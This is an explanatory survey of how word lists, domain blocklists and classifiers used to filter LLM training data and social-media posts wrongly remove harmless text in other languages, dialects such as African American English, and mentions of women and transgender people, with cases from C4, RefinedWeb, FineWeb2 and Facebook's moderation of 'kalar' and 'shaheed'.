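Developers who know a language well do not always choose a cautious filter. In *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models*, Okazaki, Hattori and colleagues (2024) started with about 2.7 billion Japanese pages and kept 173 million. Most of the loss came from removing duplicates and poor-quality text. The researchers also wrote their own list of unacceptable Japanese expressions because they suspected that a widely used list of adult sites covered too few Japanese ones. The list of adult sites comes from a university in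 Toulouse, France, which maintains it mainly to help schools and universities control internet access.

The first of two rules using the Japanese expressions removed a page if they made up more than 5% of its characters. Counting characters avoids having to split Japanese into words, and a page with a few matches survives. For example, a page of 1,000 characters could contain up to 50 characters of listed expressions.

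The second rule was much harsher. It removed a whole website if any of these conditions applied:

- More than 0.5% of its pages contained a listed expression.
- More than 0.1% of its pages contained the name of a dating site.
- The site was on the Toulouse list.

A single page with a listed expression was therefore enough to remove every page of a site that had fewer than 200 pages in the corpus. A health site could pass the first rule on every page and still be removed under the second. The same could happen to a news site with 5,000 pages if six of its articles named a dating service.

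Okazaki and colleagues say they chose recall over precision to make the trained models less likely to behave harmfully, and that their block list included many harmless sites as a result. They do not say how many. Filtering by site reduced the corpus from 185.8 million pages to 173.4 million, a loss of 6.7%, but that includes Wikipedia, which they planned to add from another source, and a large forum that they excluded by name. The 6.7% is therefore neither an error rate nor a measure of how much the expressions removed. Any mistakes were also mostly within one language, because they applied a Japanese list to Japanese text.

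### English words in web addresses

Some developers filter out adult content without searching the text of a page. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) describes an English corpus whose developers checked only web addresses for adult content. They avoided word rules like C4's because these can easily block medical and legal pages, and they avoided classifiers that judge the text because these can remove too much writing by minorities.

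They first blocked 4.6 million domains from the Toulouse list, then searched each remaining address for words from three lists of their own. *FLUX* describes a similar scheme, but with the names of the first two lists reversed. The table gives their examples of listed words, along with invented addresses that show how the rules could catch harmless pages in other languages.

| List | What removes a page | Words on the list | Harmless address that would match |
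|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | The string anywhere in the address | *xvideos*, *groupsex* | None likely |
| Hard | One whole word | *porn*, *xxx*, *orgy* | Spanish *xxx-congreso-nacional* ("30th national congress") |
| Soft | At least two matches | *sex*, *webcam*, *escort* | Swedish *sex-tips-for-din-webcam* ("six tips for your webcam") |

Penedo and colleagues left *ass* off the strict list because it occurs in *massachusetts*, and they required two soft matches so that one suspicious word would not remove a medical or legal page. But these precautions rely on knowing which harmless words are likely to match. Speakers of Spanish and several other languages number congresses, festivals and schools with Roman numerals, so *XXX* often means "thirtieth" there, and one match with the hard list is enough to remove a page.

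Searching addresses also puts pages in non-Latin scripts at risk. Their text would not match a list of words in Latin letters, but even a Russian or Thai page usually has an address in Latin letters. If someone has written a Thai person's name as *Porn Chai*, with a space, the address of a page about that person could contain *porn* as a separate word.

The filter cannot use a different word list for each language, because it runs before language detection. Developers put it first because checking an address takes much less computation than extracting and analysing the text. This did little harm to other languages in RefinedWeb, since the corpus kept only English pages. But Penedo and colleagues say their pipeline can process all languages. Their advice on adapting it covers line-by-line cleaning and the removal of duplicates, but not the words in the address lists.

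The developers checked the domain list for mistakes. In a test on 832 million pages, 6.04 million (0.73%) came from listed domains. They inspected every domain with more than 4,000 matching pages and found fewer than 100 harmless ones, including blogging platforms and news sites about popular culture. These accounted for a significant part of what the list had removed, so the developers took them off it.

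This check was an efficient way to recover a lot of text because it started with the largest mistakes, but it was likely to miss mistakes in small languages. A local news site in Welsh or Faroese is unlikely to have 4,000 pages in such a sample, so nobody would have looked at it. The check also covered only the domain list, not the three word lists.

### From English corpora to a thousand languages

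Address filters built for English have since affected text in many other languages. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes filtering web addresses to reduce adult and toxic content in FineWeb, a later English corpus. A language detector then separated the English pages from the rest. *FineWeb2* explains that its developers built a corpus of more than 1,000 languages from the remaining pages, about 60% of the extracted text. All these pages had already gone through the English project's address filter.

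It is less certain that the filter included English word pieces. *FineWeb2* mentions only a blocklist for adult content and refers to the approach used for RefinedWeb, which combined blocked domains with the three word lists. The page about the 30th national congress would be missing from the Spanish part of the corpus if the developers adopted the whole approach, but not if they adopted only the domain list.

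The developers took the address filter from the English pipeline and ran it before the steps they adjusted for each language. In those later steps, they set a separate language-detection threshold for each language, because a single threshold would have removed too much text in some of them. The best results came from a threshold of about 0.3 for Swahili and above 0.8 for Arabic and Russian. To test their choices, they trained separate models in nine languages, including Hindi, Telugu, Thai and Turkish.

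The order also makes the address filter harder to audit. The developers released a preliminary version of the corpus from before the quality filters, so other researchers can see what those filters removed. Pages blocked by their addresses are in neither the preliminary nor the final version, so a researcher would have to go back to Common Crawl and run the address filter again to find them. The effect of C4's word filter is easier to study because Dodge and colleagues published the corpus with and without it.

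*EngGPT2* (2026), which documents a recent language model, lists German, French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish text from FineWeb2 among the model's training data. A developer who downloads a finished corpus gets text that has already been filtered, and may not know which pages the filters removed.

### Labelling pages instead of removing them

In a 2022 release of OSCAR, a multilingual web corpus, Abadji and colleagues labelled pages as adult if their sites were on the Toulouse list, but left them in the corpus. This let users decide whether to exclude those pages, and it let the researchers look at what a filter would have removed, including any mistakes.

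In French, 32,870 of about 52 million pages had the label. Têtu, a magazine for LGBTQ readers, accounted for 1,063 of them (3.2%). Abadji and colleagues read the first 100 labelled French pages and judged 23 of them wrongly labelled, including two from LGBTQ sites. Most of the other mistakes involved sites that should not have been on the list, perhaps because their addresses had once belonged to adult sites. The first 100 pages are not a random sample, so 23% is only a rough estimate. These were not vocabulary errors, because the list works on domains.

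Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze (2024) followed the same policy in *GlotCC*, a corpus that concentrates on small languages. They labeled pages from sites on the Toulouse list but removed none, mainly because of the list's false positives. GlotCC has 1,275 subcorpora, each for one language in one script, and half of them contain 14 documents or fewer. In a subcorpus of 14 documents, wrongly removing one page would delete 7% of the total.

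Much of the text in very small languages also comes from religious websites, which account for about 44% of the pages in GlotCC subcorpora with 10 to 99 documents. A word list that matched harmless religious vocabulary, as the Toxicity-200 lists did in translations of the Qur'an, could therefore remove much of the text available in such a language. Toxicity-200 does not cover most of these languages, but extending such lists to them would likely cause this problem.

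Labelling has a drawback too, because harmful pages stay in the corpus and users have to decide what to do with them. Removing every labelled page leads to the same mistakes, but users can examine the labels first and correct them, or ignore them for languages where they work badly.

### Which removals were mistakes?

Only two of these projects published a count of mistakes among the pages they had flagged.

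| Project | Filter | Pages removed or labelled | Published evidence of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *mOSCAR* | English pattern | 0.5% removed, mostly English | No count, but the developers thought mistakes very likely |
| *mOSCAR* | Two Toxicity-200 entries | 0.47% to 2.13% removed, depending on language size | 568 toxic documents among 1,000 or 2,000 checked |
| Laurençon and colleagues | Share of flagged words | About 1% removed in each language | No count |
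| Penedo and colleagues | Domain list | 0.73% of pages in a test | Fewer than 100 wrongly listed domains, but no count of pages |
| Okazaki and colleagues | Site filter | 6.7% removed, including Wikipedia | No count, but many harmless sites blocked |
| Abadji and colleagues | Domain list | 0.06% of French pages labelled | 23 wrong labels among 100 checked |

Of the two counts, only the one for Toxicity-200 concerns a word list. It shows that mistakes were common among the documents checked, but not which languages they were in or which words caused them. Nobody published a similar count for the English pattern, the filter most likely to cause cross-language collisions. The evidence on that filter is only an upper limit on the average loss outside English. It does not show how much of that loss was harmless text or which languages lost the most text.

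The same developers did a more informative check on their image detectors. They inspected 1,000 removed images and found that 63.4% were unsuitable, so more than a third of the removals were mistakes. They found no unsuitable images among 1,000 that had passed, which shows that the detectors were catching most of what they should. Because a flagged image removed the whole document, the mistakes also removed the text around the images, whatever words it contained.

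## Which English dialects and communities lose text to word lists?

Researchers can compare C4, a large English web corpus, with and without its word filter, which they can't do for most languages. The filter removed pages labelled as African American English at nearly seven times the rate of pages labelled as White-aligned English. An unreliable classifier assigned the labels, but other evidence suggests that the gap is real. Nearly all the errors found in this research occur within English, not between languages.

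### What the C4 filter removed

C4's makers published the program that built the corpus but not the pages it removed, and running the program cost thousands of dollars. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot, once with the word list and once without. Any page that appeared only in the version built without the list must have contained a listed word.

Shutterstock's list, written for search suggestions, includes *sex*, *porn*, and slurs that some of their targets use for themselves, such as the form of the n-word that ends in *-a*. As Dodge and colleagues point out, people find that word less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one, but a list cannot take the speaker into account.

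The researchers grouped a random sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary to find out what the pages were about. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, health, law and politics. Some pages in a cluster about health, for example, may still be offensive, so the remaining 69% is not the share of pages removed by mistake.

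They also searched for 22 kinds of identity mention, covering gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. For each, they calculated the pointwise mutual information between the mention and removal:

PMI = log [*P*(removed | mention) / *P*(removed)]

A positive value means the list removes pages with that mention more often than pages in general. Words for sexual orientations had the highest values, well above those for races and ethnic groups. *Heterosexual* was among them, so the list seems to remove pages for discussing sexuality as well as for mentioning minorities. The phrase "same-sex marriage", for example, contains a listed word.

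Dodge and colleagues then read a random sample of removed pages, apparently 50 that mentioned "lesbian" and 50 that mentioned "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual. These percentages estimate the filter's false discovery rates, but the samples are small, so the true figure for "gay" could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 50%. Most of the removed pages they read were offensive or sexual, which is what the filter's makers meant to remove.

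The differences between dialects were much larger:

| Variety of English assigned to the page | Share of pages the list removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

These are removal rates, and nobody counted how many of the removed pages in each variety were harmless. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) counted the pages labelled as African American English again and found 447,032 without the list and 280,604 with it. That is a loss of 37%, close to the earlier figure.

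Song lyrics explain part of the loss. Nearly 15% of the labelled pages shared a run of eight tokens with hip hop lyrics before the list was applied, and 12% did afterwards. This implies that about a fifth of the removed pages contained lyrics. The true share is probably higher, because the search missed lyrics with altered spellings, such as *goin* for *going*.

There is also a case for keeping slurs on a list. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) examined moderation on Twitch, a live-streaming platform where a word filter runs before the main moderation system. On two collections of hate speech, the filter caught 37.4% of the detected hate aimed at Black people, but only 6.1% of that aimed at Jewish people and 8.6% of that aimed at Muslims. The n-word was by far the most likely reason for the difference. Removing it from the list would let more abuse through, but keeping it blocks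 people who use it among themselves. A list also gives less protection to groups whose abusers rarely use a well-known slur.

### How reliable are the dialect labels?

Both teams used a model to estimate the dialect of each text, since they couldn't ask the people who wrote millions of web pages how they speak. Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues had built the model in 2016 from 60 million tweets with known locations, combined with US census data on race and ethnicity. It gives each text a probability for each of the four varieties in the table above, and the text gets the label with the highest probability, which can be only slightly above 0.25.

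The model was trained on tweets, so it may mislabel longer web pages. It may also create some of the gap it is meant to measure. If a slur is common in tweets from mostly Black neighbourhoods, the model is more likely to label a page containing it as African American English, and the word list removes that same page. The removal rate for the dialect would then be high even if the list removed few other pages in it.

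To check the labels, Deas and colleagues had three native speakers of African American English with a background in linguistics judge whether each of 1,054 texts contained features of the dialect.

| Probability of African American English, according to the model | C4 pages | Share in which annotators found features of the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
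| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| Above 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

Weighted by the number of pages, annotators found African American English in only about 42% of the text the table covers, and the model did worst where it was most confident. Many of the mislabelled pages were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The table covers only about 60,000 pages. Most pages labelled as African American English had a probability below 0.5, and the table doesn't check those.

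These errors could have made the measured loss too high or too low, but some evidence suggests it was too low. Among the pages the model had labelled as African American English, the annotators found the dialect more often in those the list had removed than in those it had kept. If that holds for all the labelled pages, the list removed more than 37% of the real African American English among them.

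As a partly separate check, Deas and colleagues used another program to look for 17 grammatical features, including habitual *be* ("He be driving") and the missing verb in "he running". All 17 were rarer in the labelled pages after filtering, and missing verbs declined especially sharply. The word list removes these sentences because listed words appear elsewhere on the same pages, since it cannot match a missing verb. The researchers suggest that the loss may affect speakers from some regions and classes more than others, because they use these features to different degrees.

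The exact rate of 42% is therefore doubtful, but the direction is fairly well supported. The evidence is weaker for Hispanic-aligned English because the annotators checked only the African American English labels.

### African American English in newer corpora

Deas and colleagues ran the same model over 12 English corpora, sampling the largest ones. They call the dialect African American Language. The table shows some of the results.

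| Corpus | Pages labelled as African American English |
|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 without the word list | 0.11% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
| C4 with the word list | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

Even without the word list, only about one C4 page in 900 is labelled African American English, so the list makes an existing shortage worse. Several later corpora contain less of it than C4 does. FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only text that a model judges educational, has about one labelled page in 110,000. A developer who drops the word list but adds a strict quality filter could therefore end up with less of the dialect than before.

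Deas and colleagues ran 16 filters on 235,490 web texts labelled as African American English and the same number labelled as White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans and common on Wikipedia. The filters were language, toxicity and quality models, not word lists. Thirteen of them gave higher average scores to the White Mainstream English texts, making those texts more likely to be kept.

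This result needs caution because the researchers chose texts with a dialect probability of at least 0.8, and annotators had found features of African American English in less than a third of such pages in C4. Some of the low scores may therefore have gone to lists of search terms, which a quality filter should remove. The researchers also compared average scores rather than applying the cutoffs that developers use, so the result does not show how many pages each filter would discard.

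A second test used more reliable examples of the dialect. Eleven of the 16 filters favoured transcripts of natural conversation over tweets and hip hop lyrics. This is reassuring for everyday speech, but few such transcripts are online. The test did not include White Mainstream English from the same kinds of source, so it cannot show whether the filters treated the two dialects equally. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may affect representation more than filtering does.

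The pages that remain after filtering are often poor examples of the dialect. Annotators thought that 51% of C4 texts with features of African American English were unlikely to be by a native speaker. They judged most of those to be machine-written, and others came from companies imitating the dialect, with lines such as "Ball out by clicking the link below."

Filtering with the list lowered both the share of texts that the annotators thought inappropriate for a model to write and the share they thought reinforced stereotypes. But they still judged 28.9% of the remaining texts inappropriate and thought 24.5% reinforced stereotypes. Many contained disguised versions of listed words, such as *fuk* or words with asterisks. The annotators agreed only slightly about what was inappropriate, and no more than chance would predict about stereotypes, so the 24.5% figure is weak evidence.

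### Mentions of women and transgender people

Word lists can also remove text about a group, whoever wrote it. Stranisci and Hardmeier measured this with five samples of about 103,000 English web pages each, from August 2024. They used a program to find people's names and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. An average sample contained about 128,000 mentions. They then applied seven filters to the sentences or pages that contained these mentions.

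Their "post-colonial" group includes people from formerly colonised countries and ethnic minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that each of the two word lists and three toxicity classifiers removed.

| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dirty, Naughty" list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
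| Hatebase list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |

The "Dirty, Naughty" list removed about 4.0% of mentions of women and 2.2% of mentions of men. This lowered women's share of all mentions in the samples only slightly, from 21.5% to 21.2%, so most of the imbalance existed before filtering. The list also removed a smaller share of post-colonial than Western mentions for both men and women, so it did not consistently affect minorities most.

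The filters probably removed some mentions of women as intended. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions were removed, though it was not among the most common occupations of Western women in the full samples. The benchmark does not measure how many removals were mistakes.

The matching words suggest that many of the matches were harmless. *Dick* was among the list's five most common matches, and in sentences about named people it is often a first name or surname, as in Dick Cheney or Philip K. Dick. The five most common matches for the Hatebase list, which is meant to catch hate speech, included *slave* and *married to*, either of which can easily appear in a biography that isn't hateful.

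The other two filters compared pages with Wikipedia or with another collection of web pages that the researchers treated as high quality. They removed between 11% and 45% of mentions and affected men more than women. Whether women or men lose more text therefore depends on the kind of filter.

Outsiders often cannot check which filters a developer used. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers increasingly keep their filtering programs and results private. They found no description of harm filtering for ten models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. They name Dolma's developers as an exception, because that team tested its toxicity classifier on different English dialects.

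In the June 2026 audit, annotators would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters flagged. The audit also tested three guardrails, which are models that classify text as safe or unsafe while a system is in use.

| System | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged | Mentions of men flagged | Mentions of women flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dirty, Naughty" list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
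| Hatebase list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT classifier | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The guardrails do more than match words, but they show much the same pattern as the "Dirty, Naughty" list. Not every minority group had a higher rate, however. MD-Judge flagged 23.8% of non-binary mentions, a lower rate than for men. Even if a sentence passes the training-data filters, a guardrail can still flag a user's question about the same subject.

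These percentages do not apply to ordinary web text. The "Dirty, Naughty" list flagged nearly half of the cisgender mentions in this audit, but removed only 2% to 4% of mentions in the benchmark by Stranisci and Hardmeier. The audit seems to have drawn largely on sentences that at least one system had already flagged.

Such a sample can create a gap between groups even if the list treats them alike. In this invented example, the list flags exactly 3% of the sentences about each group:

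| | Transgender mentions | Cisgender mentions |
|---|---|---|
| All sentences | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sentences the list flags | 30 | 30 |
| Sentences only other systems flag | 10 | 30 |
| List's share of all flagged sentences | 75% | 50% |

Someone who looked only at the flagged sentences would conclude that the list did much more harm to transgender people. The real gap may not have arisen this way, and the web contains a good deal of pornography about transgender people that the list was meant to catch. A fair test would take all sentences about each group, flagged or not, and count the harmless ones that the list removed.

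The most extreme result, for Central American mentions, needs even more caution. The list flagged 99.3% of them, and Llama Guard flagged 95.9%. This is more likely to be because many of the sentences came from a few similar pages, such as sex advertisements, than because of anything about Guatemala or Honduras. The number of separate websites therefore matters more than the number of sentences. The Hatebase rate of 0.2% implies at least 400 sentences, but 400 near-copies of one advertisement would be little better than a single example.

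The annotators would have kept 91.3% of the sentences that guardrails flagged, but they did not think all of these were harmless. They wanted to keep some advertisements for sex workers, for instance, because removing them would make sex workers less visible. Their most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it contained practical information, such as how doctors examine a wart. Both annotators were interns, and a larger and more varied group might have decided differently.

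### English outside the United States

All the dialect figures so far use categories designed for the United States. The model has no label for Nigerian, Indian or Jamaican English, so it must put text in those varieties into one of its four groups. Deas and colleagues found that the model labelled a passage in Hawaiʻi Creole as African American English. One of their hip hop examples, "Catch am, catch am!", looks like Nigerian Pidgin. Some of the loss attributed to African American English may therefore have affected other communities.

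C4 contains very little text from several large English-speaking countries. Dodge and colleagues checked where a random sample of 175,000 C4 pages was hosted and found about 90,000 in the United States. Their ratios imply roughly 3,000 in India, 90 in the Philippines, 54 in Pakistan and 27 in Nigeria. Many people host their websites abroad, so the figures for these four countries understate how much people there wrote.

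The word list may have removed some of the missing pages, but the hosting figures don't measure how many. C4 also kept a page only if a language detector gave it at least a 99% probability of being English, which could exclude pages that mix English with another language. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite 2024 work by Lucy and colleagues on how language filters can exclude people who use non-standard varieties of English.

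No study cited here measures how often word lists remove harmless text in varieties of English from outside the United States. A flagged page might use a listed English word in a milder local sense or quote another local language, and a reviewer would need to know both the local English and the other language to tell which.

### What does the missing text do to models?

Early evidence came from *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), in which Xu, Pathak and colleagues used several methods to make GPT-2 less toxic after it had been trained. They then tested the detoxified models on tweets in African American English and White-aligned English. The models had become worse at predicting both, but more so for African American English. Their writing also got worse by a larger amount when a prompt used African American English or mentioned a minority identity.

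The researchers traced the problem to the toxicity data, in which people had too often labelled harmless minority text as toxic, so the methods learned to avoid the dialect along with the abuse. Because these methods relied on labelled examples and classifiers, the study does not directly show what happens when a developer uses a word list to remove pages.

Removing text before training could cause a similar problem more directly, because a model that sees fewer examples of a dialect has less chance to learn its words and grammar. Dodge and colleagues expected the C4 filter to have this effect but did not train models to test it. A test would train one model on C4 with the filter and another on C4 without it, using the same number of tokens, and compare how well they predict harmless text in African American English.

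Stranisci and Hardmeier cite a 2024 study by Longpre and colleagues, which found that removing toxic text from training data made models worse at recognising toxicity. Filtering meant to improve safety can therefore weaken an ability that safety tools need.

Standard benchmarks may not reveal such losses. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used keywords to remove text about AI, including nearly all negative portrayals of it, and deliberately accepted many false positives. The filter flagged 9.3% of the main training data, which the researchers replaced with other text. The resulting models performed about as well on general benchmarks as the study's other models. If replacing nearly a tenth of the documents makes so little difference, those benchmarks are unlikely to reveal the loss of a dialect that accounts for about 0.1% of pages. Deas and colleagues say that common benchmarks probably contain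 hardly any African American English, so developers have little reason to notice its loss.

Recent models can process most African American English without refusing. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used a model to translate 17,495 sentences from the dialect into standard American English. The model's safety filter blocked only ten, most of which involved sexual content about minors or violent insults. The model also recognised that *ion* can mean "I don't". Without a matching set of standard English sentences, we can't tell whether ten is unusually high, but a filter that reacted strongly to the dialect itself would have blocked far more.

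Models can also fail speakers less visibly, by changing their dialect into standard English, as the paper's title suggests. Scarce training data might contribute to this, as might later training that rewards standard English. Speakers may not want a model to imitate their dialect. Deas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in White Mainstream English. A model that follows this preference still needs enough examples of African American English to understand what its users write.

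## How have banned words on social platforms affected speakers of other languages?

People rarely learn that a training-data filter has dropped their web page, but social media users notice when a post disappears, and they may also lose access to their account. Under rules against particular words, Facebook and Instagram have removed Burmese posts about chairs, a Kenyan comment on party politics and posts by Turkish news organisations. Facebook never said what its systems had matched in Bitche, but in these cases the company has named the word. Most of the errors involved a string with several uses in one language, or a word whose meaning had changed, and none was a clear collision between two languages.

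### A Burmese slur and the word for "chair"

In May 2017 Facebook users in Myanmar found that posts containing the word ကုလား, usually written *kalar* in Latin letters, were disappearing. The word traditionally refers to people of Indian origin, but nationalists had turned it into a slur for Muslims, especially the Rohingya minority. Global Voices' *Facebook Bans Racist Word ‘Kalar’ in Myanmar, Triggers Collateral Censorship* (2017) lists harmless words and phrases that contain the same string:

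| Burmese | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *kalar htaing* | chair |
| *kalar pae* | split pea |
| *kalar oat* | camel |
| *kalarkaar* | curtain |
| *ku la* | "cure?", from *ku* ("cure") and a question word |

Facebook removed a post that asked, "So if you are a doctor, do you cure people?" It also removed posts that criticised extreme nationalism. When the writer Aung Kaung Myat told his friends that Facebook had banned an anti-Muslim slur, Facebook deleted that post too. It also stopped him from posting, liking or sharing anything for 24 hours. Dozens of users reported similar temporary bans, according to Frontier Myanmar's *Facebook ‘ban’ of anti-Muslim slur sparks outcry*.

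Nobody published a count of the harmless posts that Facebook removed. Some users wrote about chairs and split peas to see what would happen, so the published examples do not show which words caused the most errors in ordinary use.

Facebook's policy on the word *kalar* was narrower than what users experienced. In *Hard Questions*, Richard Allan (2017), then a Facebook vice-president for public policy, wrote that the company had decided to remove the word only when people used it to attack a person or group. He admitted that Facebook had had trouble enforcing this because context was hard to understand, but said the company had since been able to "get it right".

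Allan did not say whether software or human reviewers had made the mistakes. Users assumed that an automatic filter was responsible, and the post about the doctor supports this, because a reviewer who read Burmese is unlikely to have taken it for an insult. But in the last quarter of 2017, Facebook proactively identified only 13% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar, according to its *Update on Myanmar* (2018). Reviewers working quickly through reported posts, or who knew little Burmese, could also have removed posts because of the string alone.

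One user suggested that Facebook check the words next to *kalar*. A programmer could then protect posts about chairs and split peas by listing those terms as exceptions. The question about the doctor would be harder to protect, because a filter would need to work out where one word ends and the next begins, as it does in other scripts without spaces. Neither method would protect a post that discusses the slur itself.

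Facebook also lost some local help because of the removals. WIRED's *How Facebook’s Rise Fueled Chaos and Confusion in Myanmar* reports that upset users blamed members of the country's technology community, who had been helping Facebook find dangerous posts.

### "Shaheed" and Meta's list of dangerous people

The Arabic word *shaheed* (شهيد) is usually translated as "martyr", but it can also mean a witness, and it is a first name and a surname. People use it for soldiers who die for their country and for victims of accidents, natural disasters and terrorism. New Zealand's government used the plural, *shuhada*, for the people killed in the Christchurch mosque shootings. Many other languages have borrowed the word.

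Meta, Facebook's owner, removed posts that used *shaheed* for anyone on its list of dangerous individuals, but did not ban the word outright. The list is unpublished and draws on US government lists of terrorists and drug traffickers. Meta normally lets people report on, condemn or neutrally discuss those individuals, but it did not apply these exceptions to *shaheed*. Each violation counted as a severe strike, which could get an account suspended sooner.

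In February 2023 Meta asked the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews its moderation decisions, whether to keep this rule. The Board's March 2024 response, *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, reports Meta's view that the word probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. Meta also accepted, without giving a figure, that it might be removing a significant amount of speech that did not praise anyone, particularly by Arabic speakers.

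The Board described posts that the rule would remove even though they did not glorify violence. In one, a resident complains about the state of a local road named after a listed person, with *shaheed* in its name. In another, a human rights worker condemns the execution of a listed person and calls him *shaheed*. The rule required the removal of these posts, so removing them would not be a mistake by a reviewer or a program.

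The Board thought such a strict rule also encouraged mistakes about posts it did not cover. A woman might call a relative killed in a terrorist attack *shaheed* and condemn the attackers by name. The rule would allow her post, but a hurried reviewer or a simple program could easily remove it because it contained both the word and the name of a listed person.

Translation caused part of the problem. As an example of banned praise, Meta's public rules gave a sentence calling a convicted terrorist a "martyr", and the Arabic version translated "martyr" as *shaheed*. Many of the translated Toxicity-200 lists have the same weakness. The Board also warned against applying its conclusions about *shaheed* to the English word "martyr", which has a narrower range of meanings.

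After the Hamas attacks on Israel in October 2023, the Board commissioned a review of more than 12,000 public posts containing *shaheed*. Only two supported Hamas, and nearly all described Palestinian casualties without mentioning a listed person or group. This is good evidence of how people were using the word, but not of how often the rule caught harmless posts, because the rule did not apply to most of the posts reviewed and the researchers could not see those Meta had already removed.

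### The case for a strict rule

Meta defended the rule on grounds of safety and scale. Some people use *shaheed* to glorify killers, and it is hard to judge what somebody meant from a single post. One alternative Meta proposed would have required reviewers to first establish that a post was news, neutral discussion or condemnation, and then look for signs of violence. Meta expected this to need much more human review and produce substantially more errors.

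A minority of the Board wanted either to keep the rule or to adopt that alternative. Some thought that terrorist groups' use of the word for recruitment was dangerous enough to justify limiting free expression. Others pointed out that nobody had good data on the harm the word caused or on how many posts Meta was wrongly removing, and they preferred to err on the side of safety.

The majority replied that Meta's other rules would still remove posts that glorified violence. No research had shown that use of the word caused violence, although there were individual cases in which a desire for martyrdom was linked to violent acts. The majority recommended that Meta remove a post calling a listed person *shaheed* only if it broke another rule or contained one of three signals:

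- a picture of a weapon
- a statement that someone intends to carry or use a weapon, or that others should
- a reference to an attack that Meta has officially listed

Even then, the exceptions for news, condemnation and neutral discussion would apply.

Meta had wanted six signals, including military language, so it tested the Board's shorter list of three on real posts from the markets where people often used "shaheed". In July 2024 it agreed to adopt the Board's list. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024) says the three signals caught the most potentially harmful posts in initial results without restricting speech disproportionately, but it gives no figures.

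The new policy was in force by August 2025. Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025) reports that the Board's data team found a 19.5% rise in daily posts that contained *shaheed* and had more than 50,000 views. The new policy may well have caused much of this rise, but news events can also change how often people use the word. The figure leaves out posts with fewer views, which include most of what ordinary users write, and does not show how many of the additional posts were harmless.

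### Slur lists for different markets

Meta keeps separate lists of slurs for different markets, each of which is a combination of countries and languages or dialects. This should prevent many harmless words from being banned, because a word that is an insult in one market can be left off the list for another where it is harmless.

It was unclear for some time what happened when a listed word appeared outside its market. In *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022), the Board overturned the removal of a post about derogatory Arabic words. Meta had told the Board that its ban on slurs was global but that each list was specific to a market. The Board found this confusing and asked Meta to explain when and where it enforced each list. It also asked Meta to translate its instructions for reviewers into the Arabic dialects they used. Meta agreed to explain the lists but declined to translate the instructions.

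According to Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists*, if a post contains a slur in a different language from the rest of the text, Meta's software marks the word as belonging to another market's list and flags it in the review queues for all markets. Reviewers then check whether the word is used in a permissible way. If there is too little context to tell, Meta leans towards treating the post as a violation.

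This helps reviewers catch abuse that they might not recognise, such as a Turkish slur in a German post. It could also create the collisions that separate lists are meant to avoid. If the software went by spelling alone, it could flag the Swedish word *slut* as an English slur. None of the Board decisions described here involves a collision of this kind. They concern words that reviewers or software recognised correctly but that were not being used as slurs, or should not have been on a list at all:

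| Listed term | Where | What Meta removed |
|---|---|---|
| *tugeges* | Kenya | A comment mocking a politician's supporters |
| *İngiliz uşağı* ("servant of the British") | Turkey | Posts by three media organisations before elections |
| *ibne*, a Turkish slur for gay men | Germany | A gay man's video about being a Turkish speaker in Berlin |
| *chamar*, a caste name also used as a slur | India | A video about a 19th-century revolutionary, Udaiya Chamar |

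The Turkish posts had more than 1.1 million views before Meta removed them. One of the media organisations then could not publish anything new for 24 hours, and another could not livestream for three days. The Oversight Board reports that Meta later said the phrase should never have been on its lists.

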